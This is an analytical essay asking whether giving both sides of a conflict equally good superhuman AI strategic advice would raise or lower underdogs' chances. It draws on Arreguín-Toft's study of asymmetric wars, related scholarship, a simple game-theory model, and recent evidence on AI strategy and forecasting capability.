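# Does giving every side the same superhuman strategic advice take away the underdog's advantage?

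## What symmetric advice means and why it might help or hurt the weaker side

In most conflicts one side has far more people, money or force than the other, and that side usually wins. But weaker sides have won wars, brought down governments and forced changes in the law, and better strategy is one common explanation. If both sides can consult equally good AI advisers that are better strategists than any human, do weaker sides win less often than before, or more often?

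Suppose a government has postponed an election and a movement of 300 activists wants it held. The government has the police, the courts, the state broadcaster and a budget. The movement has volunteers, a few thousand dollars and some public sympathy. The movement asks its adviser whether to march, strike or boycott, in which month, and which of the government's backers are most likely to waver. The government asks its own, equally good adviser which small concession would split the movement, and whether arrests would make the crowds smaller or larger. Both get excellent answers, and it isn't obvious whether the movement is better or worse off than it would be if neither side had an adviser.

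### Resources, strategy and execution

An underdog, or weaker side, is the party with far fewer material resources in a given contest, whether or not its cause is good. Dissidents under a dictatorship, insurgents, extremist cells and a handful of plotters against an elected government are all underdogs, so anything that helps underdogs in general helps all of them.

Resources are the people, money and force that a side can commit. Strategy is the choice of what to attempt, when, and against which weakness. Execution is carrying out that choice, for example by getting 5,000 people to the right square on the right morning and keeping them from throwing stones. Strategic advice directly affects only strategy. It doesn't supply more people, and a plan that depends on discipline is little use to a group that has none.

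Symmetric advice means that both sides can consult equally good advisers, though they may not act on the advice. The strategy edge, which can favour either side, is the difference in quality between the choices the two sides actually make, so a government gains nothing from advice it ignores.

People who call an underdog clever may mean different things, and equal advice would affect each differently. Often they mean that it chose the right approach. A direct approach aims to destroy the opponent's capacity to fight, and an indirect approach aims to destroy its will to fight. The 300 activists can't beat the police in the street, but they might make the postponement so damaging that ministers give in. A conflict is same-approach if both sides use the same kind of approach and opposite-approach if they don't. The government's adviser can work out the movement's best approach about as well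 as the movement's own adviser can, and then recommend the approach that best counters it.

Cleverness can also mean inventing tactics. A new tactic gives an advantage only until the opponent finds a counter, so an underdog that relies on new tactics has to keep inventing them before the opponent counters the old ones. Good advisers on both sides would presumably speed up both inventing and countering, and it is hard to predict which would speed up more.

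The weaker side can also exploit rigidity, an organisation's failure to change its behaviour even when its members know, or could know, a better course. A police force that has always broken up marches with batons may do so again in front of cameras, even if its analysts warned against it the week before. Advice might make the least difference in this case, because a lack of knowledge didn't cause the failure.

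### The case for each prediction

One prediction is that equal advice erases the underdog's edge. Money can buy almost everything that wins conflicts except good ideas, so a poor movement beats a rich ministry by having better ideas. If both sides get a superhuman adviser, the ministry stops making the mistakes that the movement relied on. In chess, a grandmaster can start a rook down against a beginner and still expect to win, but when two copies of the same strong engine play, the side with the extra rook wins nearly every time. The stronger side also has more options. The ministry's adviser can use tax cuts, television time and helicopters in its plans, while the movement's best plan may require resources it doesn't have.

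The opposite prediction is that equal advice helps the weaker side more, because what limits that side most is a lack of good strategy. A movement can have 50,000 sympathisers and no idea what to ask of them. Governments already employ general staffs, intelligence analysts, pollsters and lawyers, so a superhuman adviser replaces good advice with better, while for activists it replaces volunteers' guesses. The weaker side also has less room for error, since one serious mistake may end a movement of 300 people, while a government can survive a bad year. On this view, shared advice has a levelling effect, meaning that it raises weak performers more than strong ones.

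Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, makes a version of this argument about violent groups. Fishman expects AI to lower the bar for targeted violence, much as AI coding tools turned mediocre engineers into good ones and let people who were not engineers build things. States will keep the most capable systems, but cheap open models are good enough for groups willing to hit soft targets imprecisely. Fishman co-founded a company that sells safety services to AI firms, which the essay discloses. A larger limitation is that the essay's main example is drones that select their own targets. Such drones add force and make attacks easier to carry out, so the example supports the general idea that AI makes weak groups more capable better than any claim about strategy.

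The two predictions rest on different assumptions about whether the underdog was the better strategist before both sides got advice. Equal advice removes the better strategist's advantage, so it hurts the underdog if the underdog had that advantage and helps it if the opponent did.

### A one-line model

A simple model makes the disagreement easier to see:

*log-odds of a weak-side win = strategy edge − resource handicap*

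The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Log-odds of 0 mean an even contest, and each increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Log-odds are convenient because advantages and disadvantages can be added together, and the probability stays between 0 and 100% however lopsided the contest.

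An underdog with a resource handicap of 2 and the same skill as its opponent has odds of about 1 to 7. If its skill exceeds its opponent's by 1, the log-odds are 1 − 2 = −1, the odds are about 0.37 to 1, and the chance of winning is 0.37 ÷ 1.37, or 27%. Symmetric advice that both sides follow reduces this skill advantage to zero, which returns the odds to about 1 to 7.

| The weaker side before advice | Strategy edge | Log-odds | Chance of winning before | Chance with equal advice |
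|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleverer than its opponent | +1 | −1 | 27% | 12% |
| Equally clever | 0 | −2 | 12% | 12% |
| Less clever | −1 | −3 | 5% | 12% |

Equal advice cuts the cleverer underdog's chances by more than half, a loss of 15 percentage points, and multiplies the less clever one's by about two and a half, a gain of 7 points. If half of all underdogs were cleverer and half less clever, they would win about 16% of their contests before advice and 12% after it, even though their average strategic edge was zero in both cases. An underdog facing long odds gains more from a strategic advantage than it loses from an equal disadvantage, because its chances can't fall far below 5%. If these were the only two kinds of underdog, equal advice would reduce the total number of weak-side wins whenever more than about a third of underdogs were the cleverer kind.

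The model treats the handicap as fixed, which may be wrong. Excellent advice might raise the handicap by teaching a government to use its resources more fully, or lower it by steering a movement towards contests in which money and police matter little. The model also assumes that both sides follow the advice to the same degree, but a rigid organisation would follow it less closely.

### Why famous victories mislead

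Whether underdogs are typically cleverer than their opponents is an empirical question, and famous victories are a poor guide to it. Suppose there are 1,000 contests, all with a handicap of 2, in which 200 underdogs are cleverer than their opponents, 300 are equally clever and 500 are less clever. (This mix is invented.) The cleverer underdogs win about 54 times, the equal ones 36 times and the less clever ones 24 times, or about 113 in total after rounding.

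Equal advice would slightly raise the number of weak-side wins in this population, from 113 to 119. Someone who studied only the original 113 wins would naturally conclude that underdogs tend to be good strategists and that equal advice would hurt them badly, because the underdog was cleverer than its opponent in nearly half of those wins. But the underdog was cleverer in only a fifth of all the contests.

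People's memory of real conflicts is probably more biased than that. A movement that collapses in its second month seldom leaves memoirs. People who know that an underdog won also tend to credit skill for what may have been luck, so they remember some winners as cleverer than their opponents when those winners were only equally clever or less so.

### What AI advisers can do in late 2026

Nobody has yet shown that an AI system gives superhuman strategic advice in a real conflict. The evidence comes from games, forecasting contests and simulated crises. AI systems beat the best humans at some closed games of strategy and roughly match them at forecasting events. Their judgement is much less certain in open-ended conflicts, where a movement or a ministry would need it.

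AI has beaten top human players at two strategy games with hidden information. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for a real-time war game that trained for seven days on four graphics processors, then beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. In Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the identity of enemy pieces, Ataraxos beat a four-time world champion 15 games to 1 with four draws, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), which relayed a report by Ars Technica. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) puts the cost of training the Stratego system at a few thousand dollars, which many underdogs could afford.

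These scores also help interpret the model's units. If the two players start level, the handicap is zero and the score directly measures the edge. The Generals.io agent's edge over the two top humans is about 1.0 and 0.6. The Stratego system's is about 1.7, counting draws as half a win. None of these would make a side with a handicap of 2 the favourite. An important difference from politics is that both systems learned by playing themselves, 163 million times in the case of Ataraxos, whereas nobody can rerun an uprising.

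A general language model is the most likely replacement for a human adviser, but the evidence on these models is more mixed. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments of Colonel Blotto, a game about spreading limited resources over several fronts. Each entrant divided 100 campaign trips among nine states, and whoever sent more trips to a state won it. More than 200 people took part, and when language models joined, humans still filled all of the top ten places. The best entries concentrated on several states and left a few trips in the others, while the models tended to submit simpler, more stereotyped splits. But entries closed in early November 2025, and language models can improve a lot in a year.

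Forecasting shows how quickly AI can gain on human experts. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events. *Not So Fast*, a reply from the superforecasters' own company, Good Judgment, criticized the comparison because the human baseline dated from 2024. A live contest at the forecasting site Metaculus avoids that problem. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference small enough to be easily explained by chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

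Besides predicting events, a strategist has to answer conditional questions such as "if we strike in May, what follows?" Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions in a test about a year earlier. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute expected gradual improvement and thought in November 2026 that AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions. Even a good conditional forecast may not show what causes what. For example, strikes might tend to come when a government is already close to falling, so that a strike predicts the fall without causing it.

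Simulated crises test judgement more directly. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models bluffed, built reputations and often read their opponents well, but they also misjudged badly when facing a deadline. Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its open-ended games against rival models but only two of six with a time limit, while GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games and six of eight with a time limit. No model ever chose any of the eight options that conceded something, even when it was losing. An adviser with that habit would serve an underdog badly, since a weak side often has to make concessions to survive.

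Newer models have replaced the ones Payne tested, and the design of the game may explain part of the result. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a simulated border crisis in which AI players kept finding ways to avoid war until the designers gave one side the explicit aim of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson played only a few runs, which they say can't separate the effect of the game from the disposition of the models. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no war game built on language models should inform policy without an auditable safety case, and lists "failure of strategic imagination" among the dangers.

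The same adviser might help the 300 activists less than it helps the government. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested models on that year's Middle East conflict, giving them only the information available at each moment. The models reasoned well about military posture and material constraints but were less reliable where many actors pursued unclear political aims. A government moving police and supplies has more problems of the first kind, while the activists, who need to guess which ministers will waver, have more of the second.

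## How often weaker sides have won wars, and how far strategy explains it

Famous underdog victories are a poor sample because they leave out the underdogs that lost. The longest list that includes both is of wars. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, the political scientist Arreguín-Toft (2001) identified 197 wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was much stronger, and found that the weaker side won nearly 30% of them. He also argued that the two sides' strategies predict who wins such wars better than any rival explanation. The count is fairly reliable, but the evidence for the claim about strategy is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

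### How Arreguín-Toft measured power and strategy

The wars come from the Correlates of War database and had at least 1,000 battle deaths a year on average. For each side, Arreguín-Toft multiplied population by the size of the armed forces. He halved the stronger side's figure, because strong states usually have other commitments, and kept only the wars in which the halved figure was at least five times the weaker side's. By this measure, the United States and its allies had an advantage of about 53 to 1 over North Vietnam in 1965.

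The threshold is 10 to 1 before the halving, but the measure multiplies population by number of soldiers, so a country with 3.2 times as many of each already reaches it. Some of the underdogs on the list may have faced an enemy only about three times their size, and occasional wins by such sides are less surprising. Arreguín-Toft also counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the strong side. That makes sense for a rebel army whose main aim is to survive, but it counts the Korean War, which ended in an armistice, the same as an outright victory for the weaker side.

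He then classified how each side fought. A strong side could attack directly, by trying to destroy the enemy's forces or capture what they defended, or it could use what he calls barbarism, which means systematically violating the laws of war, mostly by harming civilians. A weak side could defend directly, by using its own forces to stop the attack, or it could wage guerrilla warfare, which means wearing down the attacker while avoiding pitched battles. He treats barbarism and guerrilla warfare as indirect approaches because they mainly target the enemy's will to fight.

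When a direct attack meets a direct defence, both sides agree on what counts as winning and nothing offsets the strong side's greater power, so it should win quickly. Guerrillas avoid that kind of contest. They leave farms, towns and their own families exposed to gain time, and an army that can't tell them from civilians tends to kill civilians, which stiffens resistance. A direct attack on guerrillas should drag on and eventually fail as long as they have somewhere to hide and people willing to feed and inform them.

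Barbarism should fail against a direct defence and succeed against guerrillas. Against a conventional army it usually means bombing, which takes a long time and tends to strengthen civilians' will to resist, as German bombing did in Britain. But guerrillas depend on cover and on civilians, so an attacker willing to destroy both can beat them. Russia fought the Murids, Muslim tribes of the Caucasus, for almost thirty years and won only after cutting down most of Chechnya's forest and using heavy artillery against their mountain strongholds. Arreguín-Toft doesn't recommend barbarism, because he thinks an attacker who wins this way fails to secure its political aims afterwards. France used torture to defeat the insurgents in the city of Algiers in 1957, but the scandal increased opposition to the war at home, and France gave up Algeria within a few years.

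On this theory, underdogs should usually lose wars in which both sides use the same approach and win those in which they use opposite approaches, because opposite approaches make wars last longer. A side with an overwhelming advantage and its public both expect a quick victory. If the war drags on, its leaders have to escalate or look incompetent, and pressure at home to stop grows even if the army is winning its battles.

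### What he found

The results fit the theory well. Weak sides won 63% of opposite-approach wars (14 of the 22 listed in the appendix) but only 24% of same-approach wars (35 of about 147). The remaining wars in the appendix lack data on strategy. If approach and outcome were unrelated, a gap that large would occur less than once in a thousand times. Opposite-approach wars also lasted longer, averaging 4.9 years compared with 2.7 years for same-approach wars.

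Arreguín-Toft uses Vietnam as his test case and divides it into four contests that ran roughly side by side:

- American bombing failed to break the North's will.
- American units beat North Vietnamese regulars in pitched battles so consistently that the North moved more of its effort into the guerrilla war.
- Operations to find and destroy the guerrillas failed, largely because heavy firepower killed civilians and turned villagers against the Americans.
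- The Phoenix programme, which assassinated guerrilla leaders and which he classes as mild barbarism, worked.

By his account, the United States had defeated the North militarily by 1969 but withdrew in 1973 because the war had taken too long. He adds that North Vietnam had one army trained for pitched battles and another trained for guerrilla war, so it could change approach more easily than the Americans. Most armies can't switch easily because their equipment and training suit one kind of fighting. Advice to switch helps a side much less if it has prepared for only one approach.

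### Other reasons why the strong lose

Andrew Mack's 1975 article *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* explained these defeats by what each side had at stake. As Arreguín-Toft summarises it, the weak side is fighting for survival and the strong side isn't, so the strong side's public, or rival members of its elite, will force it to quit first. On this account, underdogs have to hold on, but they don't have to be especially clever. *Why Strong Militaries Still Lose* offers a related explanation based on legitimacy, and urges planners to treat public opinion and legal norms as affecting who wins.

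Arreguín-Toft has three objections to Mack. Strong states often convince themselves that a small war is vital, as Britain did in South Africa and the United States did in Vietnam. Mack's argument doesn't explain why some lopsided wars end quickly and others last for years. And if unequal power produces unequal resolve, weak sides should have won about as often in 1820 as in 1980, but they didn't. He accepts that political pressure makes strong sides quit, but he thinks it does so only after an unexpected delay. Strategy still matters because an underdog trying to outlast its opponent needs a way to survive in the meantime, such as guerrilla warfare. But how much each side cares about the outcome is mostly beyond a strategist's control, and equal advice wouldn't change it much.

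Foreign help is a rival explanation that is harder to deal with, because it is a resource that population and army size don't capture. By those measures, a rebel movement counts as weak even if a superpower arms it. According to a review in Small Wars Journal, the defence analyst Jeffrey Record concluded that weaker sides rarely win, and that when they do, it is almost always through some combination of stronger will, better strategy and foreign help. He also found that foreign help is common among insurgents who win, though it doesn't guarantee success.

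Researchers disagree about how much outside support helps insurgents. In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), Lyall and Wilson studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. They estimated that, since 1918, a government's chance of winning was 87% lower if the insurgents had both foreign aid and a refuge in a neighbouring country than if they had neither. That figure is rough, because its 95% interval runs from 52% to 119% and a probability cannot fall by more than 100%. The Dupuy Institute's *Third-Party Insurgencies* (2016) reports an analysis of 89 cases that found outside support was not a primary driver of insurgent success.

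Arreguín-Toft checked whether foreign help could explain his result. He found that among weak sides that received none, the chance of winning was still three times higher when the two sides' approaches differed than when they matched. This is good evidence that the weak sides that won with an opposite approach weren't simply the ones with patrons, but it doesn't show that foreign help is unimportant. Souva (2007), reviewing the book version of *How the Weak Win Wars*, adds that arms makers have long sold to countries their own governments disliked, so a weak side without a patron may still have had modern weapons.

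The political scientist Patricia Sullivan distinguishes between two kinds of aims a strong side can have in a war. An army can achieve some by force alone, such as seizing territory or removing a government. Others depend on the target's compliance, such as getting a government to change its policy and keep to the change. According to the Scholars Strategy Network's *Patricia L. Sullivan*, a summary of her research, major powers' military interventions lasted 15 months on average and succeeded 75% of the time when force could achieve the aim. When the aim required compliance, they lasted 36 months and succeeded less than half the time.

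Sullivan tested a model built on this idea on all 122 wars and interventions since the Second World War in which the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, China, Britain or France fought a weaker opponent. According to the University of Georgia's *power play*, the model gave the right result in 80% of them and put the chance of success at 7% for the Soviet Union in Afghanistan and 93% for the United States in the 1991 Gulf War. *Characteristics of Successful U.S. Military Interventions* (Kavanagh, Frederick and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern in 145 American interventions since 1898. The United States achieved about 63% of its political objectives, but its success rate fell over time as its objectives became more ambitious.

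Sullivan agrees that strategy and resolve matter, and the long, unsuccessful interventions she describes closely resemble Arreguín-Toft's opposite-approach wars. But the two explain the outcomes differently. If the Soviet Union was likely to fail in Afghanistan because it wanted something Afghans could refuse to give, then the guerrillas' skill mattered less, and the main strategic mistake was the Soviet decision to intervene with that aim. A strong side with a good adviser might not start such a war. The underdog's skill would lie in finding contests in which the opponent needs its cooperation. For example, a government that needs dockworkers to load ships is easier to beat than one that only needs protesters to go home.

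### The same guerrilla strategy with different results

Lyall and Wilson's data are harder to reconcile with the view that the underdog's choice of approach explains its success, because they include only insurgents who fought as guerrillas. The weak side's basic approach stayed the same for two centuries, but the results changed. Great powers defeated their insurgents in nearly 81% of cases before the First World War and in 40% afterwards. For other states the figure fell from 80% to 33%. A war that ended in partial concessions doesn't count as a win for the state. Souva complained that Arreguín-Toft's combined figures concealed how often guerrilla warfare had failed. In Lyall and Wilson's data, it seems to have failed about four times in five before 1914.

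Lyall and Wilson think the change came from how states built their armies. Until the First World War, most soldiers were infantry who bought, requisitioned or looted supplies locally. They were often brutal, but they dealt with local people constantly and learned who was feuding with whom, so they could identify the insurgents. Later armies used tanks, trucks and aircraft, which needed fuel and spare parts that villages could not supply. Soldiers moved to large, isolated bases, fewer of them were infantry, and they knew much less about the people around them. Such an army punishes the innocent along with the guilty, and people who would have stayed neutral join the insurgents for protection.

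Lyall and Wilson estimate that since 1918 the most mechanised armies have been about half as likely to win as the least mechanised ones, other things being equal. The 95% interval for that reduction is wide, from 7% to 89%. Being a foreign occupier cut a state's chances of winning by about 59%. Rough terrain made no measurable difference, though many people think it helps guerrillas.

Mechanisation can't be the whole explanation. On its own it explained very little of the variation in outcomes after 1918, and the same period brought mass literacy, nationalism and the end of the European empires. Lyall and Wilson accept that several of these changes could explain the difference between the two eras. Guerrilla warfare was already old and widely known, though, and it began to succeed much more often without its strategy becoming obviously cleverer. If Lyall and Wilson are right, twentieth-century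 guerrillas won largely because their opponents spent decades building armies that were poorly suited to fighting them.

### Did the approach cause the result?

Arreguín-Toft acknowledges that a correlation between approach and outcome can't prove that one caused the other, so he added case studies.

The 63% win rate for weak sides in opposite-approach wars rests on only 22 cases, so it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 43% to 80%. The classification of a handful of wars therefore matters, and some are hard to classify. A footnote in the article lists the American war in Vietnam as an opposite-approach war, while the appendix lists it as a same-approach one. The appendix also lists France's war in Indochina, the Algerian war of independence and the Soviet war in Afghanistan as same-approach wars that the weak side won. As a result, four of the most famous guerrilla victories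 count against the theory. Moving all four to the opposite-approach group would strengthen the result, with weak sides winning 18 of 26 opposite-approach wars and 31 of about 143 others. The doubtful classifications therefore don't all favour the theory, but the result still depends heavily on the judgement of someone who already knew how each war had ended.

One of his rules makes this worse. He counted a bombing campaign that killed civilians as barbarism if the strong side continued it after its own damage assessments had cast serious doubt on whether it worked. A campaign that was clearly working wouldn't meet that test, so the rule tends to put only failed bombing into the category that the theory expects to fail against a direct defence. The rule can affect only a few wars, but a few matter when there are only 22.

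Wars in which the strategies changed are another difficulty. Arreguín-Toft classified the 29 wars in which they changed in sequence by their last phase. Britain, for instance, beat the Boers in South Africa after it had turned to concentration camps, so he counts that war as a same-approach war that the strong side won, as the theory predicts. Classified by the phase in which British columns chased Boer guerrillas, it would have been an opposite-approach war that the strong side won, the opposite of what the theory predicts. He replies that the rule makes the test harder to pass overall, because strong sides are better able to recover from a failed approach and the rule hides their failures. When he counted the phases separately, the pattern was sharper: weak sides won 78% of opposite-approach phases and 23% of same-approach ones. But the phases of one war share the same terrain, population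 and foreign backers, so counting them separately adds less evidence than it appears to.

A deeper problem is that sides don't choose their strategies at random. Souva suggests that the choice probably depends on geography, technology, the type of regime and the leader, any of which could affect the outcome directly. Guerrilla warfare needs a refuge and a supportive population, and an underdog that has both is better placed whatever strategy it chooses. Lyall and Wilson similarly object that Arreguín-Toft's simple comparison of percentages doesn't control for terrain, regime type or how lopsided each war was. Arreguín-Toft's answer, at least about refuge and support, is that a side can have both and still not fight a guerrilla war. France had both in 1870 and considered a guerrilla war after its army's defeat at Sedan, but surrendered because it didn't want to lose Paris. So some sides had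 a real choice, but this example doesn't show how many.

It can also be unclear whether strategy explains a strong army's win. Good Authority's *COIN and selection effects* (2010) relays an argument by the scholars Daniel Branch and Libby Wood about counterinsurgency doctrine, the methods armies use against guerrillas. A foreign power using these methods needs local allies who can gather good intelligence and help build institutions, but it needs the doctrine least where it has such allies. Generals may therefore credit the doctrine for a win that the circumstances made likely.

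Weak sides also choose which wars to fight. If one sees no way to win, it can give in or keep quiet, and there is no war to record. A revolt that the army crushes in a week, with 200 dead, isn't in the database either. The figure of nearly 30% therefore covers only underdogs that thought they had a chance or had no alternative, and that fought long enough to be counted. Dan Reiter, in an exchange published by H-Diplo (2011), argues that democracies win most of their wars mainly because they choose them more carefully. Underdogs' wins could have the same explanation. Strong sides also choose their wars, which would lower the underdogs' share of wins, so it is hard to know whether the figure is too high or too low overall. Deciding not to fight may be some of an underdog's best strategy, and these figures don't include it.

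### The rise in weak-side wins

Weak sides have won more and more often since 1800, and Arreguín-Toft offers this as further support for his theory. He argues that after the Second World War the great powers prepared for fast mechanised war in Europe, while movements in Algeria, Cuba, Malaya and elsewhere copied the long guerrilla war that Mao had won in China. This led to wars in which the two sides took opposite approaches. Such wars did become more common, but not by nearly enough to explain the rise in weak-side wins.

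| Period | Wars the weak side won | Opposite-approach share of wars | Weak-side wins expected from approach alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 12% | 6% | 26% |
| 1850–1899 | 21% | 10% | 28% |
| 1900–1949 | 35% | 16% | 30% |
| 1950–1998 | 51% | 22% | 33% |

The shares of wars won come from Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, and the shares of opposite-approach wars come from the 2001 article. The last column assumes that weak sides won 63% of opposite-approach wars and 24% of the rest in every period. If so, the spread of opposite-approach wars would have raised the weak side's share of wins by about 7 percentage points, roughly a sixth of the actual rise. Most of the increase came in wars where both sides used the same approach. Counting stalemates as wins, weak sides won 2 of about 30 such wars that began before 1850 and 12 of about 30 that began in 1950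 or later. Something other than a difference in approach was helping them. Nationalism, foreign weapons and opposing armies unsuited to the job are all plausible explanations.

### How much credit strategy deserves

The wars that Arreguín-Toft could classify include 49 wins for the weak side. In 22 of the wars, the two sides took opposite approaches. If weak sides had won these at the same rate as the others, they would have won about 5 of them instead of 14. Fighting differently from the opponent therefore accounts for about 9 of the 49 wins, or a little under a fifth, even if the whole correlation is causal. The true figure is probably lower, because some of those underdogs also had better terrain, more popular support or a less committed enemy. Some of the credit also belongs to the strong side's mistakes, because a mismatch depends on both sides' choices.

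Strategy covers more than the choice between direct and indirect approaches. Japan beat Russia in 1905, and Israel beat a larger coalition in 1967, using the same direct approach as their opponents, and good planning and timing surely helped. These data don't measure that kind of skill, so strategy in the broad sense may account for a good deal more than a fifth, but the data can't show how much more.

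Underdogs' defeats matter at least as much as their victories for judging what advice could do. The two sides used the same approach in about 147 of the roughly 169 classified wars, and the weak side lost about 112 of those. Some of the losers had no refuge or popular support and couldn't have fought as guerrillas. Others fought as guerrillas until the strong side attacked the civilians who supported them. But if even a quarter of the 112 losers missed a better approach that was available, that would be 28 wars, about three times as many as the 9 that underdogs won through a difference in approach.

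## What happens when both sides choose their approach well

Many weak sides have lost wars in which a different approach might have served them better. But advice to change approach is worth less to the weak side if the strong side gets equally good advice, because the strong side will change its own approach in response. A simple game-theory calculation using Arreguín-Toft's figures shows that the weak side would win more often than it has historically, as long as it is capable of fighting either way and its opponent can't predict which way it will choose.

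### The choice of approach as matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then reveal their coins at the same time. One player wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. A penalty kick in football is much the same, because the goalkeeper wants to dive to the side the kicker picks, and the kicker wants to shoot to the side the goalkeeper leaves open.

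In a lopsided war, the strong side wants the two approaches to match and the weak side wants them to differ. Arreguín-Toft argues that every strategy has an ideal counterstrategy, so a side that can predict its opponent's strategy can greatly improve its chances. On his figures for whole wars, the weak side's chances of winning are:

| | Strong side attacks directly | Strong side attacks indirectly |
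|---|---|---|
| Weak side defends directly | 24% | 63% |
| Weak side defends indirectly | 63% | 24% |

He gives one figure for all the matching pairs and one for all the differing pairs, so the table is based on the assumption that both kinds of match are equally bad for the weak side and both kinds of mismatch are equally good. The calculations that follow are illustrations that use his figures, but he doesn't make them himself.

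Neither side can safely use the same approach every time. If weak sides always fight as guerrillas, strong sides can learn this, attack the civilians and cover that guerrillas depend on, and hold them to winning 24% of wars. Fighting as guerrillas most of the time helps only partly. Suppose weak sides do it in 70% of wars and strong sides respond by attacking indirectly every time. The approaches then match in 70% of wars, and weak sides win 24% of those and 63% of the rest, or about 36% overall. If weak sides instead choose each approach half of the time, at random, the approaches match in half of the wars whatever strong sides do. Weak sides then win 43.5% overall, the average of 24% and 63%.

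Game theorists call this kind of random choice, with fixed probabilities, a mixed strategy. The strong side can protect itself in the same way by also picking each approach half of the time, and then the weak side can't win more than 43.5% of wars whatever it does. When both sides choose like this, neither can improve its results by changing only its own behaviour, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. So the weak side should expect to win 43.5% of wars if both sides choose well.

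That is far above the weak side's historical rate of nearly 30%, because in the past the approaches matched much more than half of the time. The weak side's chance depends only on how often they match:

*weak side's chance of winning = 63% − 39% × share of wars in which the approaches match*

The two sides' approaches matched in about 87% of the wars that Arreguín-Toft could classify, which brings the weak sides' overall win rate to 29%. The approaches may have matched so often because weak sides chose badly, because they had no real choice, or because strong sides saw what they were doing and adapted. Good advice would help weak sides a lot in the first case and much less in the other two.

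The result also qualifies the one-line model, in which the resource handicap stays fixed and resources determine the outcome when both sides get equal advice. In log-odds, a weak side that wins 24% of the time faces a handicap of about 1.2, and one that wins 43.5% faces a handicap of about 0.3. The strong side has the same number of soldiers in both cases, but they are less useful when the weak side fights in a way that avoids them.

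### The advantage of moving last

All of this assumes that the two sides choose simultaneously. If one side can see the other's choice before making its own, the other gains nothing by choosing at random. The range of outcomes is wide, and it is even wider using Arreguín-Toft's figures for the separate phases of each war.

| | Weak side's chance, whole wars | Weak side's chance, phases of wars |
|---|---|---|
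| Strong side sees the choice and moves last | 24% | 23% |
| Both choose unpredictably | 43.5% | 51% |
| Weak side sees the choice and moves last | 63% | 78% |

The 51% is less encouraging than it looks because it is the chance of winning one phase, and a side can win a phase and still lose the war.

The Boers' decision to fight on as guerrillas shows the risk of moving first. In March 1900 the British captured Bloemfontein, one of the Boer capitals, and the surviving commanders met to decide whether to surrender. According to Arreguín-Toft, they were closely divided, and faith in British restraint tipped them towards continuing. They were in effect relying on Britain not to target their families. Britain responded with concentration camps, in which as many as 28,000 Boer women and children died, and won the war. A good adviser might have estimated that risk more realistically, but it couldn't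 have hidden a guerrilla war from the British once the fighting had begun.

To move last, a side has to see the opponent's approach and then switch its own, which most armies can't do quickly. An adviser that finds the right response within an hour is of limited use to a general who needs three years to retrain the infantry. So when both sides have the same advice, the one that can switch faster moves last. In Vietnam, the North could switch faster because it had two armies.

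Strong sides can turn to barbarism more quickly than they can build a new army. Arreguín-Toft says it tempts governments that want to avoid the burdens of a long war, such as mobilising reserves, raising taxes or losing more soldiers. In the equilibrium above, the strong side would have to use barbarism half the time. A government that refuses to harm civilians is therefore predictable, and on these figures a weak side that can fight as guerrillas would beat it 63% of the time.

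American marines in Vietnam used a lawful alternative. They worked with local villagers to secure one hamlet at a time, then patrolled outwards until they reached the area secured by the next unit. Arreguín-Toft considers this militarily effective, but it could succeed only in the long term, and a long war favoured the guerrillas.

### How much of the gain survives

The 43.5% figure assumes that every weak side can fight indirectly, but some lack the refuge and popular support that guerrilla warfare needs. If a strong side knows that its opponent can only fight directly, it will attack directly, and the weak side will win only 24% of the time. If half of all weak sides are in that position, their average falls to (43.5% + 24%) ÷ 2, or about 34%. If about three-quarters are, the average falls to the historical 29%, and weak sides gain nothing when both sides get good advice.

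The calculation also assumes that the choice of approach caused the whole difference between 24% and 63%, which is unlikely. If only half of that 39-point gap were causal, the weak side would have to win about 26.5% of the time when the approaches match and 46% when they differ to keep the historical average at 29%. The equilibrium would then be halfway between those two figures, at about 36%.

| Share of the gap that is causal | Every weak side can fight either way | Half can only fight directly |
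|---|---|---|
| All of it | 43.5% | 34% |
| Half of it | 36% | 31% |
| None of it | 29% | 29% |

Because there were few opposite-approach wars, the weak side's equilibrium win rate could be anywhere between about 34% and 52%, even if the whole gap is causal and every weak side can freely choose its approach.

Weak sides seem most likely to gain a little, perhaps a few percentage points. They do at least as well as they did historically in every combination in the table, but all of the combinations assume that the strong side can't predict what a weak side with a real choice will do. If it can always predict this, the weak side wins 24% of the time, or 26.5% if half of the gap is causal, both of which are below the historical rate.

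### When each side can ask what the other will be told

The strong side doesn't need to see the weak side's choice if it can predict it, and shared advisers could make prediction much easier. Suppose the government and the 300 activists use the same AI model. Officials can describe the movement's situation to the model, ask what the movement should do next, and prepare for the answer. On the war figures, each extra 10 points of accuracy in the strong side's predictions lowers the weak side's chance of winning by about 4 points. That chance is 36% if the predictions are right 70% of the time, and 28% if they are right 90% of the time.

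Language models' advice is usually easy to predict in simple tests, even though the models produce text by sampling words at random. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a probability of 49% and "0" otherwise. The models answered "0" almost every time, as if told to give whichever answer was more likely. Turning Gemini 2.5 Pro's randomness setting up to its maximum made almost no difference.

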